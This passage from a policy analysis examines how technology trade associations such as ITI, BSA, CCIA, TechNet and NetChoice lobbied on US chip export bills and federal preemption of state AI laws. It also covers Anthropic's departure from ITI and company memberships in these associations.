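An ITI spokesperson replied that Anthropic had left because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against advancing the bills in the NDAA. ITI thus used "consensus" for a position it knew at least one member rejected. Amodei had lobbied for chip restrictions in person since at least February, so Anthropic's general view can't have surprised ITI's staff. It is unknown whether Anthropic formally objected before ITI sent the letter, or how many objections would have stopped it.

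The spokesperson also said that "our membership is aligned" against the bills, a claim that may overstate the agreement even among the companies that stayed. OpenAI had called for stronger export controls in June, though it had not necessarily endorsed these three bills. Members with little interest in chips could also have gone along with the letter without a firm view.

Nothing public connects ITI's letter to Nvidia's own $10 million campaign to sell more chips to China, which its general counsel, Tim Teter, led, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia is the obvious suspect if one company pushed for the letter, but a company that lobbies heavily for itself has less need of an association, and several other members sell chips abroad. ITI had also opposed mandatory tracking for a year, so its staff could have written at least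 that part of the letter without a request from anyone.

Anthropic had less reason to stay than Microsoft or Amazon had in 2025. Chip exports are central to its policy work, and it had its own lobbyists in Washington. If it had stayed, ITI could have kept counting it among the companies whose "collective opinions" such letters express. Anthropic was also used to disagreeing with its peers. Axios noted that it had split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. It was also the only major company that had not signed, in its own name, a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

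ITI's help in March did not change Anthropic's position on the bills, and there is no sign that ITI expected it to. ITI could help Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute without harming its other members, but helping it on chip exports would have meant abandoning the members that sell chips.

### The bills after Anthropic left

The bills' prospects improved during the autumn. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version of the NDAA by mid-October, but the Senate's version was still its armed services committee's text. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders then agreed to include the three bills in the final package and still needed approval only from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee.

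Scott endorsed the bills on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this his first signal of support. Later that day he opened a hearing on export controls with Huang as the witness. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

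Huang told Scott he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A year and a half earlier, Nvidia had mocked Anthropic's stories of smuggling involving lobsters and baby bumps. Huang didn't confirm those stories, but he conceded the problem that the Chip Security Act is meant to solve.

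Nvidia had also begun to adopt tracking on its own. Three days before the hearing, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This weakens ITI's argument that a tracking law would deter foreign buyers, since many will face tracking anyway. ITI could still reply that customers may trust a supplier's requirement more than a government's.

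At the hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked whether Huang "now" favoured it. The question suggests that Nvidia had softened its public position, though Faisal's account does not show how far. If so, the company with perhaps the most to lose from the bills was moving away from the position that ITI had described three months earlier as its members' consensus.

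As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the NDAA, and both chambers still had to vote on it. All three bills that ITI had asked Congress to remove remained in the package, but opponents had won some concessions. The ban on Blackwell sales was shorter, and negotiators had softened the MATCH Act to let ASML and similar companies service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright. The Blackwell ban had been shortened by July, before ITI's letter, and no published account credits ITI with either change.

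## ITI among the other technology lobbying groups

Anthropic gave up one way to lobby Congress when it left ITI, but technology companies have many others. Five associations overlap most with ITI on AI policy. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents makers of business software, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents a wider mix of technology and communications companies. TechNet calls itself a network of chief executives and senior executives, NetChoice campaigns for light regulation of the internet, and Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, also lobbies on AI.

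### Which companies pay which groups

Google pays ITI, the US Chamber and all the other groups except, it seems, BSA. *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, Google's list for 2025, includes them among the groups that get the largest contributions from its US policy team. The table combines this list with other companies' disclosures, the associations' own statements and outside reports, as of early December 2026. Each cell gives the year of the latest evidence. A blank means that membership is unconfirmed, though the company may well belong.

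| Company | ITI | BSA | CCIA | Chamber of Progress | NetChoice | TechNet | US Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2026 | Not listed, 2026 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 2026 | | | | | 2024 |
| Amazon | 2026 | Not listed, 2026 | | 2022 | | 2026 | |
| Meta | | Not listed, 2026 | | | 2023 | | |
| Nvidia | 2026 | Not listed, 2026 | | | | | |
| OpenAI | 2026 | 2026 | | | | Joined, undated | |
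| Anthropic | Left, 2026 | Not listed, 2026 | | | | | |

The BSA column comes from the member list in a letter that BSA (2026) sent to the Senate commerce committee on 10 July. The chief legal officers of Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's executive council, and TechNet announced OpenAI's membership in an undated statement. CCIA (2023) and two other associations named Meta as a NetChoice member in a court brief.

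The evidence on Chamber of Progress is older. *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, listed Chamber of Progress among the groups Amazon supported in 2022. The report also named Amazon, Facebook and Google among Chamber of Progress's founders, but Facebook's role as a founder does not show that Meta still funds the group.

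Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* includes ITI and the US Chamber but none of the other five. Microsoft may still have belonged to some of them, because it discloses only the dues that one of its departments pays. BSA is also missing from the list, yet it counts Microsoft as a member.

Microsoft's list gives its ITI dues as between $100,000 and $499,000, of which $81,375 was not tax-deductible. For Accenture, the non-deductible share in about the same period was 17.5%. If the same share applied to Microsoft, its dues were exactly $465,000, which is probably the true figure because it is a round number within the range. That is nearly twice what Accenture paid, which suggests that ITI charges the biggest technology companies more. Microsoft paid the US Chamber even more, at least $500,000.

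BSA's letter lists 44 members, mostly companies such as Salesforce, SAP and Adobe that sell software to other businesses. None of them mainly sells chips, so BSA has little reason to fight over chip exports. ITI's members range from chip manufacturers to chatbot developers, so it can speak on more subjects, but its members also have more to disagree about.

### How the groups lobby

ITI concentrates on federal law, trade and technical standards. Technology Magazine says its work focuses less on consumer products than on "the fundamental backbone of technology". BSA is its closest counterpart in federal lobbying, but defends narrower interests. In its July 2026 letter, BSA asked the Senate to divide legal duties among the companies that develop, modify and deploy a model. A software company that builds on OpenAI's model would then not be responsible for how OpenAI trained it.

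TechNet specializes in state legislatures. It has eight regional directors and reports that in 2024 it worked on 775 bills in 45 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., and that its position prevailed 87% of the time. That rate is less impressive than it looks, because most state bills fail. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast, so a group that opposed all of them would have prevailed on about 88%. The comparison is rough because TechNet's figure covers an earlier year and many subjects besides AI.

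Other groups also work on state bills. BSA (2026) opposed California's AB 412, an AI transparency bill, on 1 June. NetChoice (2026) opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, in testimony dated 3 March. It argued that existing consumer protection and privacy laws already covered AI's risks, and recommended passing only the bill's educational provisions. CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing the next day. After the legislature passed it, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill.

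When lobbying fails, NetChoice and CCIA can sue. NetChoice's *About Us* lists an early case against a Maine law on minors' use of online services, which the state repealed in 2010 after NetChoice won an injunction. The two groups later challenged Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate content. CCIA now runs a litigation centre, so its warnings about lawsuits are credible. When the White House published its AI framework in March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it but said an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

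ITI has supported such cases but has not brought them itself. In December 2023, it joined Chamber of Progress, TechNet and others in a Supreme Court brief supporting NetChoice against Florida and Texas (Chamber of Progress, 2023).

The groups also appeal to different politicians. Chamber of Progress presents itself to Democrats as a progressive voice for technology. NetChoice lists limited government among its principles. According to a biography published by ICANN, the internet domain name coordinator, NetChoice's president has served on a board of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators.

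This difference showed on 28 January 2026, when 43 organisations asked Congress for temporary preemption of some state AI laws. CCIA and NetChoice signed the letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (Americans for Prosperity, 2026), alongside mostly conservative groups. ITI, TechNet, BSA and Chamber of Progress did not. The letter praised President Trump's "foresight" on AI, which would have been awkward for Chamber of Progress to endorse. Not signing did not necessarily mean opposing preemption, since ITI had called for it in its own name seven weeks earlier.

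The U.S. Chamber also has the advantage of being able to speak for companies outside the technology industry. When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised it on behalf of small businesses and start-ups. The Semiconductor Industry Association, by contrast, speaks only for chip companies, so it doesn't have to satisfy any member like Anthropic on export controls.

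### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The groups' differences matter most when they respond to the same bill. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, came out on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

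In return, developers would have got a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. The office of Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new standards.

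ITI praised the draft, while TechNet was more cautious. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said the draft should help advance "the long-overdue conversation in Congress" about national rules and that the group looked forward to taking part. She did not endorse the bill or object to any part of it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from other industry groups, as well as from civil society and labour.

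BSA's letter to the Senate, sent five weeks later, helps explain why some software companies might have been disappointed. BSA wanted federal law to preempt state rules on both the development and the use of AI. Most of its members build AI into products for other businesses, so state rules on use are the most likely to affect them, and the draft left those rules in place. BSA also wanted frontier safety rules to cover only models that pose material national security risks and to include narrow requirements for reporting incidents.

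Groups that favour stronger regulation thought even the draft's limited preemption went too far. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said it would turn the existing floor of state AI law "into a federal ceiling".

On 23 July, the same two lawmakers and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set transparency, independent audit and incident reporting requirements that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill covered only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it regulates.

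Five days later, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. CCIA was not among them, which is weak evidence that it disapproved, because legislators choose whom to quote and a group may support a bill without issuing a statement. The positions of ITI, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress on the bill are unclear.

On 19 November, after elections that gave Democrats the next House majority, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that replaced the ban on new state obligations with floor preemption. Frontier developers would then have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state rules, so they would lose most of the benefit preemption was supposed to give them.

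The change left the associations in a difficult position. TechNet had asked in June for national rules that would avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation", and BSA had asked for preemption of corresponding state requirements. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depended on CCIA's own assumptions. A floor would remove much of that supposed benefit.

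As of 29 November, it was still unclear whether CCIA would accept a floor, Broadband Breakfast reported. An association that rejects the revised bill risks appearing to oppose safety rules just as Democrats take over the House, while one that accepts it gives up what it told Congress its members needed.

### What a company gains by paying several groups

A company that funds several groups can use different ones to reach different politicians. Google, for example, can support Chamber of Progress for its access to Democrats and NetChoice for its access to conservatives. The incoming Democratic majority probably makes Chamber of Progress more useful than it was in 2025.

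It can also make support for a position look broader than it is. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for the AI provision that ITI backed that month, named Google, Meta and ITI separately. It also named the Consumer Technology Association, the Cato Institute, Americans for Tax Reform and at least three other groups on Google's 2025 list. Google thus appeared once under its own name and at least seven more times through groups it pays. At least ten of the 43 organisations that signed the January 2026 letter on preemption were on Google's list.

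The associations also fund other groups. ITI and ITIF, a technology think tank, both signed the 2023 brief for NetChoice. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists ITI, along with Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic.

These payments don't prove that Google controls what the groups say. Google's list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the consumer group Public Knowledge and American Compass, which supported the three chip bills that ITI tried to stop. Many of the conservative signatories would probably have opposed state regulation without any money from Google. But a legislator who sees 43 names on a letter is likely to overestimate how many of them reached their position independently.

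Critics argue that companies also use associations to avoid blame. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024) accused large technology companies of using NetChoice to fight popular laws while protecting "their brands from backlash". Tech Oversight similarly quoted Wired's description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members. Accountable Tech and Tech Oversight both campaign against the companies they describe.

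Amazon's own account supports part of the criticism. Brian Huseman, the Amazon executive who once chaired ITI's board, wrote in a letter posted on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website that many groups Amazon funds "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the company". Huseman added that Amazon publishes its contributions above $10,000 each year. The public can therefore see which groups received these contributions, but not which of the groups' positions Amazon wanted.

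Chamber of Progress's rules give its corporate partners no vote or veto over its positions, and the group says it does not speak for any of them individually, according to its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*. A partner can therefore disown any position. ITI attributes its positions to its members collectively, so disagreeing with them was more awkward for Anthropic as an ITI member than it would have been for a Chamber of Progress partner.

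Companies may pay several groups because the groups do different work, and this innocent explanation fits much of the evidence. ITI works on trade and standards, TechNet follows bills in 45 states, and CCIA has offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. Microsoft's memberships fit the explanation particularly well, since BSA covers business software and ITI covers much of the rest of Microsoft's business.

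A division of subjects among the groups is a weaker explanation for their lobbying on state AI laws. Between December 2025 and July 2026, ITI, the US Chamber, CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and BSA all argued for national rules over differing state ones. Google pays at least five of them. In Connecticut, it was probably paying both associations that opposed SB 5 within a day of each other. A division of subjects also can't explain why CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed a single brief in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon in 2023.

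Even so, the associations may be repeating one another without anyone having planned it. Each has to show its members that it is working on their most pressing problem, which in 2026 was often state AI law. A company that joined TechNet for its work on state taxes, for example, would still gain another ally on AI.

Companies also lobby in their own names. Amazon spent about $9.66 million in 2025 on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C., on top of its federal lobbying, according to its *2025 Political Engagement Statement*. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic had its own draft of a federal AI bill by October, a month after leaving ITI. A company that writes its own bill doesn't have to bargain with chipmakers or cloud providers over the wording. But legislators know which company wrote it and have no assurance that the rest of the industry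 will accept it.
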